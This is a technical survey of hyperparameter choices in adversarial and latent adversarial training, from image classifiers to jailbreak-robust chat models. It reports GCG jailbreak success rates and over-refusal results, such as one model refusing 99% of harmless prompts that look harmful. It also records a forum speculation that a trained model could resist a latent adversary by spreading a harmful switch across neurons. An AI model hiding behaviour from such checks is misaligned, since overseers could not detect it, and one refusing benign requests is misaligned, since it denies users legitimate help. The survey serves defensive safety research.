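Another solution is to measure the perturbation in a space whose scale is known in advance. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, do this with a generative model, which they train before the classifier. Its encoder maps an image to a latent vector, and its decoder maps the vector back to an image. Training makes the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Their method, LVAT, searches for the worst latent change of length at most ε, decodes the result, and penalises the divergence between the classifier's predictions on the original and decoded images:

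$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x)+\delta))\big)$$

The perturbation acts on the generative model's latent vector, and the classifier receives an ordinary image. The classifier's hidden activations can grow without weakening the attack, because the generative model doesn't change while the classifier trains.

Osada and colleagues perturbed the latent space of Glow, a generative model, and found that a radius of 1.0 worked best on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. Ordinary VAT used 2.5 on SVHN and 10 on CIFAR-10, or 3.5 and 8 with data augmentation. This suggests that a radius in latent space doesn't need to be adjusted for each dataset, but the evidence is weak because Osada and colleagues tried only 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for Glow. They kept the penalty weight at 1, as in VAT.

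The best radius is not always the same fraction of the latent vectors' typical length. Osada and colleagues tried both Glow and a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, and the best radius was 1.0 for each. That is 2% of the typical length for Glow, whose latent vectors have 3,072 entries, as many as the image, and a typical length of about 55. It is 9% for the autoencoder, whose latent vectors have 128 entries and a typical length of about 11.

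To get the simpler radius, the user has to train a good generative model. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no augmentation, the test error was 16.9% with VAT, 13.9% with the autoencoder and 9.9% with Glow. With augmentation, the autoencoder did worse than VAT (14.6% against 11.4%), which Osada and colleagues attribute to its blurred reconstructions. These error rates are on clean images, so they show that the perturbations regularise well but not whether the classifiers resist an attack.

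### One radius for several layers

Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, perturb the input and two hidden layers of an image classifier at the same time. Their method, SLAT, computes the gradient of the loss at each of these layers in one backward pass and takes a single signed step there, as FGSM does at the input. If the step size at layer k is $\eta_k$, the loss increases to first order by

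$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\big\|\nabla_{h_k}L\big\|_1$$

In principle, every layer needs its own step size. Park and Lee used 8/255 for every layer, which reduces SLAT's three settings to one, and found in preliminary tests that this worked well enough without tuning each layer. However, 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range and has no such meaning in a hidden layer. Park and Lee varied the step size only from 60% to 100% of 8/255, and robust accuracy was high at the top of that range, so a larger hidden-layer step might have worked as well or better.

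On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with SLAT had 44.6% accuracy against AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training collapsed to 0%, and seven-step PGD training reached 48.7% but took more than three times as long as SLAT. The choice of layers mattered far more than the step size. Accuracy was 0% when SLAT perturbed the input and two later layers instead of the input and two early ones, and 43.6% when it perturbed all four hidden layers. With a shared radius, the user doesn't have to set one for each layer but still has to choose which layers to perturb.

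Park and Lee also found smaller gradients at the perturbed layers after training with SLAT. This is weak evidence of a flatter function, because making activations ten times larger also makes the gradient with respect to them ten times smaller. The AutoAttack result is better evidence, because that attack changes the image and is unaffected by rescaling the hidden units.

### A limit for each token or for the whole prompt

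A radius can apply to each token separately or to the whole sequence. If each of T tokens can move by ε, the total change has an ℓ2 length of at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le\;\varepsilon\sqrt T$$

A radius of 0.05 per token therefore allows a total change of 0.5 over 100 tokens. Converting in the other direction is less exact, because a limit of 0.5 on the whole sequence also allows the adversary to move a single token by 0.5, ten times the per-token limit. This matters for jailbreaks, where success may depend on a few words.

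A limit on the whole sequence also allows less change per word, on average, in longer texts. Miyato and colleagues applied their text-classification radius this way. Spread evenly, a radius of 5.0 moves each word of a 239-word review by 0.32 and each word of a 20-word review by 1.12. A per-token limit allows the same change to each word at any length, so the total allowed change grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

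In latent adversarial training (LAT), the total size of the perturbation also depends on how many layers are perturbed. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers and limit the perturbation at each one separately. They perturb only the prompt tokens, because the adversary and the model are trained towards different replies. If a limit of ε applied to each token at each layer, the combined length of the perturbation across 100 prompt tokens and four layers could reach ε√400 = 20ε. This combined length is only a rough guide to the perturbation's strength, because a change at an early layer passes through all the later ones.

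| Source | What the adversary changes | Norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, on text | Normalised word embeddings | ℓ2, whole sequence | 5.0 on IMDB |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | ℓ2, each token | 0.05 to 0.3 of the average embedding length |
| *Small Data, Big Noise* | Embedding layer | ℓ∞ | 0.0001 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Four hidden layers | ℓ2 | 2.0 |
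| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embedding layer and three hidden layers | ℓ2 | 6.0 |

The smallest number in the table comes from *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), which perturbs embeddings to make fine-tuning more robust. Part of the difference is due to the norm. For an embedding with 768 entries, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0001 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 0.0028, which is about 28 times the radius but still far below 2.0.

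The norm's scope, per token or over the whole prompt, can determine whether the radius has any effect. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a radius of 2.0 with eight attack steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If the attack starts from zero, each step changes every entry by at most 0.001 (as a signed step would), and the activations have 4,096 entries, then eight steps move each token by at most 0.008 × √4,096 ≈ 0.51. A per-token limit of 2.0 would then never restrict the attack, and the step size would determine its strength. A limit of 2.0 on a whole prompt of 100 tokens could restrict it, because the total change could reach 5.1. Anyone who rescales a radius therefore also needs to rescale the step size. Published radii are comparable only if the papers state the norm, its scope and the layer, and, for hidden layers, the typical activation length.

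### Jermyn's limits on the adversary

A latent adversary can be restricted in ways other than by a norm. In a 2022 forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn proposed the method for language models and argued that it would fail without several restrictions. For example, if the goal is to stop the model from ever writing a certain word, an adversary with access to the final layer can force that word. The model can't learn to prevent this, so training on it achieves nothing.

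Jermyn therefore suggests keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. He expects researchers to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models, and thinks these limits would carry over to larger ones. Limits that are too loose are easy to notice because the Surgeon always wins. Training could also start with strict limits and relax them as the Agent learns to handle the edits. This resembles the ramps used in image classification, except that the radius would grow as the Agent succeeds rather than on a fixed schedule.

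Later versions of LAT follow this advice only partly. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, so their adversary acts close to the output. Perturbing only the prompt has part of the same effect as avoiding the last layers, because the model computes everything after the first word of its reply at later token positions, which the adversary can influence only indirectly.

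One reader objected to capping the size of each edit. An Agent might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a very large number, and might register them by making one normally small activation very large. A Surgeon limited to small edits could not make this change directly. It would have to find many small changes earlier in the network that together produce it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader proposed limiting the total size of the edits instead, measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, so that the Surgeon could make a few large edits or many small ones. Edits to later layers could count more toward the limit.

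Jermyn replied that he would like the cap to depend on the Agent's weights. If inputs and weights are around 1, activations in a network with d layers of N neurons cannot grow much beyond $N^d$. For 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, this is 10³⁰, which is far too large to be useful. He also gave a tighter bound, the product of the layers' largest eigenvalues. (For general weight matrices, it should be the product of the largest singular values.) If each of 10 layers can stretch a vector by at most a factor of 2, the product is 1,024. Such a cap would grow when training enlarges the activations, but it is a worst case that real activations may never approach.

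He also favoured penalising the Surgeon for the size of its edits, which corresponds to a perturbation penalty with weight γ. A penalty does not solve the problem of units and can make it worse. For a linear loss with gradient g and a penalty of γ‖δ‖₂², the Surgeon's best edit raises the loss by ‖g‖₂²/(2γ). Making the activations ten times larger reduces the gradient tenfold, so this increase shrinks by a factor of 100. With a fixed ℓ2 radius ε, the increase is ε‖g‖₂ and shrinks only by a factor of 10. Activations therefore need normalising at least as much with a penalty as with a radius.

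Another reader asked whether such training would push the Agent to make its internals harder to tamper with instead of making its behaviour safer. Jermyn agreed that this pressure exists but hoped that real robustness would be easier to learn. The simplest way for the Agent to resist tampering is to enlarge its activations, which a relative limit prevents, but it could still use subtler methods, such as spreading a harmful switch over more neurons than the Surgeon is allowed to edit.

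### A bound for linear transformers

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derive a bound in which the effect of the radius depends explicitly on the scale of the embeddings. They study linear transformers, whose attention is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem and one more for the model to solve. An embedding matrix W maps each example's input to an embedding, and training perturbs each of the N embeddings by up to ε. The test attack instead changes the inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak may add text to the end of a prompt.

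If $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained matrix W, which measure how much it stretches different directions, the expected error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The proof assumes a particular starting point for training and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. For a given W, a larger ε makes the first term smaller. This may explain why training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the input.

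Multiplying W and ε by the same number c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the leading term by c⁴, so the term stays the same. For example, with singular values 1 and 2 and ε = 1, the part of the term that depends on W and ε is (1 + 16)/(1 + 1) = 8.5. If the embeddings and ε both become ten times larger, it is 170,000/20,000, which is still 8.5. If only the embeddings become ten times larger, it is 170,000/10,001, or about 17. It would also be 17 without adversarial training, so the fixed radius now has almost no effect.

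The trained model has the same property. Its prediction depends on W and ε only through

$$W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W$$

where Λ is the covariance of the inputs and Γ is a matrix that depends on Λ and N. Scaling W and ε together multiplies the inverse by 1/c² and the two outer factors by c each, so every prediction stays the same. In this model, only the size of ε relative to the embeddings matters.

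However, the theorem does not support using the average embedding length as the exact unit. In the bound, the effect of ε depends on its size relative to the smallest singular value, while the average length depends mostly on the large ones. A radius of half the smallest singular value increases the denominator by only 6%. Fu and Wang therefore extend CAT with a penalty on the spread of the singular values and test it on six chat models.

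The bound covers only robustness, so it can't identify the best radius. For fixed embeddings, a larger ε always gives a better bound. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, W = 1 and a very long prompt, the trained model predicts 1/(1 + ε²) times the correct answer. Its predictions on clean prompts are half the correct size at ε = 1 and a tenth at ε = 3. The leading term is still smaller at ε = 3, because the loss of accuracy falls in the O(1) term, which does not change with ε.

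## How much do the settings matter when language models are trained on latent perturbations?

Badly chosen settings can ruin a language model, but the published sweeps are too small to show how precisely users need to choose them. Most vary one setting on one or two models, with a single training run per value. Earlier work gives little guidance on where to start. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues chose their radii by experiment, and He and colleagues note that both groups chose which layers to perturb the same way.

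### The radius

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma-2B, a small chat model, with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3 of the average embedding length. They used CAPO, the relative of CAT that needs no utility data, and also varied its coefficient β between 0 and 0.5. CAPO compares the model under attack with the original model on the unattacked prompt. If h is the logarithm of the factor by which the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful reply, the loss is

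$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

A smaller β requires a larger departure from the original model. At β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the refusal's relative probability should rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. At β = 0.05, the target is 10 and the factor is about 22,000.

They measured utility with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and robustness with the GCG attack's loss, which stays high when the attack fails. They report in the main text that a larger ε or a smaller β gives more robustness and less utility. The results for β fit this claim. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowered the GCG loss from 6.1 to 0.8 and raised the MMLU score from about 25%, the score from guessing, to 38%.

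For ε, the appendix describes the opposite trend. As ε rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, the GCG loss falls from about 14.9 to near 0, and the MMLU score rises from 0 to about 39%. Swapping the two ends would restore the expected direction, but then a radius of 0.1 would give an MMLU score of 0, whereas the main Gemma model, trained at 0.1 with β = 0.25, scored 37.5%. The sweep shows that some combinations in this range destroy the model, but it doesn't reliably show which ones. The paper's simpler comparison of attack success rates is more useful. GCG succeeded against the original Gemma 70% of the time. CAPO training without any attack lowered this only to 67.5%, while training at a radius of 0.1 lowered it to 17.5%.

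Fu and Wang varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 on two larger chat models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Vicuna's utility fell rapidly under CAT as the radius grew, and CAT was also very sensitive to the radius on Qwen. Their own method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, was less sensitive. But they trained CAT with λ = 0.5 and ER-CAT with λ = 0.1, and the lower weight alone could make ER-CAT look less sensitive. To first order, a change in the radius alters the penalty in proportion to λ, so raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 would add five times as much to CAT's loss as to ER-CAT's.

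Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report a much flatter curve in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They apply LAT to 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The latent adversary pushes the model to agree with each statement, and training teaches it to disagree anyway. The model becomes much more resistant to harmful requests, even though the training data contain none. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on harmful requests fell steadily as the ℓ2 radius grew, with little further gain above ε = 1. They trained at ε = 6, well into the flat part, and argue that this makes the exact value unimportant.

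That argument leaves out utility, which can change even when the attack success rate stays flat. A model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero. The plateau may also come from the attack. A larger radius would add little if an adversary with radius 1 could already force the model to agree with every statement, or if the 16 PGD steps were too short to reach the edge of the larger ball.

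Outside chat models, *Small Data, Big Noise* gives the most complete grid. It perturbs embeddings while fine-tuning BERT-base, a small language model, to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. With 1,000 training examples, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 66.4% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy with perturbations:

| ε | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 9.4% | 65.6% |
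| 1 | 2.8% | 70.2% | 67.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| 0.01 | 4.4% | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.001 | 63.0% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| 0.0001 | 72.9% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| 0.00001 | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.6% |

The useful range of radii is narrow in the ℓ∞ norm. A radius ten times the best one gives lower accuracy than training without perturbation, and a radius a hundred times too large leaves accuracy near chance. Accuracy seems less sensitive to the radius in the ℓ2 norm, with similar results at 0.1 and 1. In the ℓ1 norm, accuracy barely changes with the radius because the attack changes only one number.

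Much of the difference between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 columns comes from the units in which the two norms measure a perturbation. The algorithm as written applies the ℓ2 limit to a whole batch. A batch of 32 sentences with 40 tokens each has about 980,000 embedding entries, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.0001 would have an ℓ2 length of about 0.1, and a change of 0.01 would have a length of about 10. Training with either norm would then work well near an ℓ2 length of 0.1 and fail near 10.

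If the perturbed loss is lower than the clean loss, the step has overshot, so the paper's algorithm divides ε by 10 and tries again. This safeguard would not catch a radius so large that the perturbed loss is high and training fails anyway. The paper lists ε's sensitivity across datasets as a limitation. It also found embedding perturbations less effective on generative tasks, so the grid is only weak evidence about chat models.

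### The layer and the tokens

Merzouk and colleagues restricted the adversary to one layer at a time and found the largest reductions in attack success at layers 8 to 16 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. Perturbing only the embeddings or only the last layers was much less effective. They suggest that the middle layers represent abstract traits, while the embeddings are still close to the words and in the last layers the output is already fixed.

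The default setup perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and it reached any given attack success rate in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer did. Spreading the attack over the network may itself help. But if each layer gets the full radius, the combined adversary is also stronger, and perturbing a single layer with a larger radius might work as quickly.

*Small Data, Big Noise* reports the opposite ranking. Perturbing the embeddings gave 57.6% accuracy on the banking task, while perturbing encoder layer 1, 5 or 10 gave between 6.2% and 6.7%. The paper concludes that perturbations near the input better capture realistic variations in language.

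The perturbation was probably too large for the encoder layers, which would explain the results at least as well as the choice of layer does. Even 57.6% is almost nine points below ordinary LoRA with the same amount of data, and 15 points below the paper's own best result from perturbing embeddings, so something other than the layer must have differed from the main experiments. The encoder results also resemble the failures in the ℓ∞ column, where a radius of 0.01 on the embeddings gave 4.4%. A fair comparison would tune the radius separately at each layer, because activations differ in length between layers.

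A defence can also fail because it covers too few tokens. He et al. trained classifiers with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and learns a small correction to the activations at one layer. Their GCG attack appends ten tokens to a text, and the classifier's prediction is based on the last token. On Pythia-1.4B, the attack succeeded 61% of the time when ReFT corrected only the last token and 26% of the time when it corrected the last 20, with no change in clean accuracy. He et al. prove that attention can carry the effect of the other nine attack tokens into the last one even when that last token is corrected.

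GCG was also much more successful when the correction was in a late layer than when it was in an early or middle one. By a late layer, the perturbation has passed through most of the network, so few layers remain in which to remove it. This result concerns where the defence acts, not where the adversary does, but it is consistent with Merzouk and colleagues on avoiding the last layers.

### Loss weights, cut-offs and stopping

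CAT's loss weights come from R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues kept them, but found in preliminary experiments that the away term tended to dominate the loss. The models then overfitted to refusing and stopped answering harmless requests.

The toward loss is −log p for the refusal, and its gradient fades as p approaches 1. The away loss is log p for the harmful reply, which keeps falling as p approaches 0 and so has no minimum. Its gradient with respect to a token's score is 1 − p, which is largest when the harmful token is already very unlikely. With equal weights, a harmful token at a probability of 0.01 still produces a gradient of 0.99, while a refusal token at 0.99 produces one of only 0.01. Lowering λ slows the fall in the harmful token's probability but still leaves the away loss without a minimum.

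Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off c, below which a loss L′ almost stops counting:

$$L=\begin{cases}L' & \text{if } L'>c\\[2pt] 0.999\,c+0.001\,L' & \text{if } L'\le c\end{cases}$$

Their paper prints the inequality reversed, which would stop learning where the loss is still high. They set c to 0.5 for the toward loss and to −5 for the away loss, or −7.5 on Llama-2-7B. If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, training largely stops raising the probability of refusal tokens once it is typically 0.61, and largely stops lowering that of harmful tokens once it is typically 0.007. CAPO needs no such floor because its squared loss also penalises overshooting the target.

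Fu and Wang found that these cut-offs reduced utility and relaxed them to 1 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of 0.37 and 0.05. They measured utility as a length-corrected win rate, the share of replies that a judge model rates above those of an older reference model. The table gives win rates and any GCG success rates they report, averaged over five replies per prompt.

| Model | Before training: win rate, GCG | CAT, strict cut-offs: win rate | CAT, relaxed cut-offs: win rate, GCG | ER-CAT, relaxed cut-offs: win rate, GCG |
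|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9%, 84.6% | 23.6% | 36.7%, 12.6% | 65.1%, 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0%, 74.6% | 12.1% | 15.8%, 7.4% | 29.1%, 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7%, 41.0% | 67.7% | 67.5%, 23.6% | 65.8%, 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0%, 11.2% | 52.5% | 45.7%, 3.4% | 29.7%, 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1%, 71.2% | 71.1% | 77.1%, 20.6% | 74.1%, 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0%, 41.8% | 38.9% | 41.8%, 18.0% | 40.4%, 16.0% |

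Relaxing the cut-offs raised Vicuna's utility by 13 points and that of three other models by 3 to 6. It made no difference on Llama-2 and lowered Llama-3.1's utility by almost 7 points. Without attack results for the strict cut-offs, we can't tell whether relaxing them improves the tradeoff between robustness and utility or just exchanges some robustness for utility.

The last two columns compare CAT at λ = 0.5 with ER-CAT at λ = 0.1, so both the weight and the regulariser differ. A lower λ should raise the win rate and leave the model easier to attack, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. On the other four models, ER-CAT had a lower win rate and a lower GCG success rate, so the weight alone can't explain the differences. Training CAT at λ = 0.1 would separate the two effects.

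The mix of training data can also act as a weight. Both groups use seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. CAT's formula averages the two kinds of loss separately, so this ratio doesn't affect λ. If an implementation averaged all the losses over the mixed batch, the effective λ would fall from 0.5 to about 0.07.

When the loss has no clean term, the length of training controls the trade-off between the training objective and utility. Merzouk and colleagues use neither utility data nor a penalty for moving away from the original model. They stopped training Qwen3-8B at step 30 because utility began to fall after that. Choosing this step is much like choosing λ, but it takes only one run, with utility measured during training.

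The choice of utility measure is therefore critical. Merzouk and colleagues also trained a standard LAT model and stopped when its scores on knowledge, arithmetic and factuality tests began to drop. On 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, that model refused 99%, compared with 53% for the original model and 66% for the one trained on personality statements. Such tests don't reveal excessive refusal, so a stopping rule based on them can let training run far too long.

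### Does AdamW cancel the weight?

Fu and Wang also varied the coefficient of ER-CAT's regulariser, written ω below (the paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to CAPO's β). The loss is

$$L_{\text{CAT}}+\omega\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ̄ is their mean. The adversarial weight λ stayed the same, so this sweep doesn't measure sensitivity to λ.

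| ω | Vicuna: win rate | Vicuna: GCG | Qwen2.5: win rate | Qwen2.5: GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.0% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.4 | 57.2% | 12.0% | 74.5% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 65.1% | 16.4% | 74.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.6 | 70.3% | 30.0% | 65.9% | 14.2% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 68.7% | 14.6% |
| 1.0 | 59.7% | 16.2% | 72.2% | 18.8% |

They conclude that ω makes little difference. That is hard to accept for Vicuna, where the win rate ranges from 57% to 70% and GCG's success rate from 12% to 30%. But the results don't change steadily with ω. GCG's success rate rises to 30% at ω = 0.6 and falls to 17% at 0.8.

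Across the six Vicuna runs, a higher win rate always comes with a higher GCG success rate (12.0%, 13.8%, 16.2%, 16.4%, 17.0% and 30.0%). The runs seem to have ended at different points along one tradeoff between utility and robustness, and ω doesn't predict where. Random variation between runs could explain this. Repeating one value of ω with several seeds would show how much of the range is noise.

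Fu and Wang attribute the weak effect to AdamW, the optimiser they used, which divides each parameter's average gradient by its recent typical size:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon_0}$$

Here m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε₀ is a tiny constant. The formula omits weight decay, which AdamW applies separately. Multiplying the whole loss by 10 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 10, so the step stays the same. If only one term of the loss is multiplied, the mixture of gradients changes, and AdamW doesn't generally undo that.

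Suppose that for one parameter the CAT loss has a steady gradient of 1 and the regulariser has one of −0.8. The total gradient is 0.6 when the penalty weight ω is 0.5, 0.2 when ω is 1, and −0.6 when ω is 2. AdamW takes almost the same step in the first two cases and a step in the opposite direction in the third. Changing ω can therefore have little effect until the total gradient changes sign. If the gradients are noisy, ω matters more even before that point, because a smaller average gradient then produces a smaller step.

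The explanation might still hold for ω. The regulariser depends only on the embedding matrix, and Fu and Wang trained LoRA adapters on that matrix and on the attention layers' query and key projections. The attention adapters therefore get their gradients from the CAT loss alone. If the regulariser's gradient is much larger than the CAT gradient on the embedding adapter, AdamW also cancels most of the effect of changing ω on that adapter. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients during training would test this.

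The choice of λ still matters. The adversarial and utility terms act on the same adapters and often pull in opposite directions, so changing λ changes which way the parameters move.

### Transfer to other models

The same settings can harm one model much more than another. In Fu and Wang's experiments, CAT with a radius of 0.05 and λ = 0.5 lowered Mistral's win rate by 75 points and Qwen2.5's by only 14.

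Merzouk and colleagues are more optimistic. They tuned their settings on Qwen3-8B and reused the radius and layers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On Llama, attack success fell substantially and general abilities held up. On Mistral, attack success fell by an average of 82% across six kinds of attack. GCG's success rate fell from 78% to 3%, but the rate for direct harmful requests fell only from 79% to 33%. Most utility scores held up, though the score on one word-prediction test fell from 68% to 59%.

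One setting, the number of training steps, did differ between the models. It was 8 for the Mistral model and 30 for the Qwen model, although Merzouk and colleagues describe it as untuned. This difference is substantial because the length of training controls the balance between robustness and utility in their method.

He and colleagues searched over layers and radii for each model and chose different values each time. Their models classify film reviews (IMDB), detect spam (EnronSpam) or do an artificial password task (PasswordMatch).

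| Method | Model and task | Perturbed layers | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT, all parameters trained | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 4 of 32 | 1.0 |
| LAT, all parameters trained | Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 8 of 36 | 1.5 |
| LAT, all parameters trained | Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 4 of 24 | 0.5 |
| LAT with ReFT | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 4 of 32 | 0.5 |
| LAT with ReFT | Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 18 of 36 | 0.5 |
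| LAT with ReFT | Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 4 of 24 | 0.2 |
| LAT with ReFT | Pythia-1.4B, spam | 12 of 24 | 0.2 |
| LAT with ReFT | Pythia-1.4B, passwords | 18 of 24 | 0.3 |
| LAT on personality statements | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Embeddings, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 |

Differences in what the norm covers could account for much of the gap between the radii of 1 and 6. He and colleagues perturb only the last 20 tokens at one layer. If their limit covers all 20 tokens together, a radius of 1.0 allows about 0.22 per token when spread evenly. If the limit used by Merzouk and colleagues applies to each token at each layer, a radius of 6 allows a combined length of 60 over 20 tokens and five layers. These differences don't explain why the radius varies from 0.5 to 1.5 across the LAT runs of He and colleagues, which all perturb the same number of tokens in the same way.

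The chosen layer depends on the task. With ReFT on Pythia, it was 4 for film reviews, 12 for spam and 18 for passwords. The radius depends on which parameters the user trains. Switching from full training to ReFT on film reviews halved the radius on Llama and more than halved it on Pythia, with the layer unchanged. A user therefore can't look up one good radius for a model and reuse it for every task.

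Differences in reporting may explain much of the disagreement over the radius. Merzouk and colleagues describe a whole curve and find it flat, while He and colleagues report the best combination from each search. A search always produces a best combination, even when the settings perform equally well and chance determines which one scores highest. With 100 attacked examples, a success rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so several neighbouring settings could be about equally good. Attack success and clean accuracy for every point on the grid would settle the question.

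The findings are compatible if reused settings work adequately but are not the best. Merzouk and colleagues expect that tuning for Llama and Mistral would improve their results. For the same task on a related model, it seems reasonable to start from a published radius and set of layers, as long as the user checks utility during training and stops early if it drops. For a new task, the results on Pythia are a reason to search over layers again.

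Latent training may sometimes be the wrong method at any of these settings. On the password task, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against a classifier trained with LAT on all parameters, compared with 92% against the undefended classifier. R2D2, which trains on actual adversarial text, reduced the success rate to 4%. The inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens change a large part of the text. He and colleagues suspect that robustness to latent perturbations carries over poorly to attacks that change so much of the input.

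## How can the search be made affordable and judged fairly?

Every combination of radius and weight needs its own training run. With ten attack steps per update, adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so a grid of 25 combinations needs about as much computation as 275 ordinary runs. Most research on reducing the computation these searches need uses image classifiers, which are small enough to train hundreds of times. This research also shows that a careless comparison can easily make one setting or method look better than another.

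### Searching within an accuracy budget

*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi et al., 2019) varied the training radius ε and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. A share s acts as a penalty weight of λ = s/(1 − s).

Duesterwald and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-32 on SVHN at 50 combinations of perturbation radius and share of adversarial examples, ten times each. They then attacked every network with PGD at a fixed test radius, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. Robustness rose with both settings up to a point and fell sharply when both were large, probably because the networks were too small to learn from such strong attacks. The best region differed between the datasets, and SVHN had several separate peaks. They conclude that no single setting suits all cases. Some of the smaller bumps may come from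 their plotting method, which drew a smooth surface through only five radii.

They then searched for the most robust network whose clean accuracy was at most β points below that of ordinary training. These are the best combinations that a grid search of 50 trials found:

| Data | Budget β | Adversarial share (λ) | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 (6.1) | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
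| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 (0.96) | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | None | 0.48 (0.92) | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 (0.28) | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the budget raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 1.7 points, a much better compromise that a search for robustness alone would have missed. The MNIST network was 1.8 points below ordinary training, slightly over its budget, probably because the search checked the budget on validation images and the table gives test results. A user with a strict limit should therefore leave a small margin.

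Duesterwald and colleagues also compared grid search with random search and with TPE, a method that uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Random search did best with few trials, and TPE did best overall. All three came close to their best result after about 50 trials. With TPE, they saved every result and applied the budget afterwards, so one search can be used for several budgets. For very tight budgets, random search and TPE sometimes found no acceptable network.

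### Separate settings for the two phases of training

Adversarial training often starts from a network that has already had some ordinary training. Both phases need a learning rate, a batch size and a momentum, which sets how much of the previous update carries over to the next. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested whether the two phases should use the same values. They ran 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, which took about 50,000 GPU hours.

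Using separate values reduced the error by up to 80% on clean inputs and 43% on adversarial ones. These reductions are relative, so an 80% reduction would lower an error of 20% to 4%. They are also the largest gains across all the settings tried for the ordinary phase, including poor ones. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best configuration with separate values to the best with shared values, the average reduction was only 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error, which would lower an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%.

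Separate values also enlarge the search from 320 combinations to 2,560, which is a lot of extra computation for a gain of that size. The ten configurations with the largest gains used a lower learning rate and a smaller batch in the adversarial phase, so a smaller search could try only those two changes and otherwise keep the values from ordinary training.

### Cheap attacks as proxies

A user can also save computation by first comparing settings using a weaker attack, then training only the most promising ones with the full attack. Mendes and colleagues tested how well the errors of networks trained with weaker attacks predicted the errors of networks trained with 20-step PGD at the same settings. The time savings in the table are for ImageNet.

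| Training attack | Correlation with 20-step PGD | Training time saved: median, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | Above 95% on ImageNet, above 90% on CIFAR-10, as low as 53% on SVHN | 54%, 83% |
| PGD, 5 steps | Above 95% on ImageNet, above 80% elsewhere | 42%, 66% |
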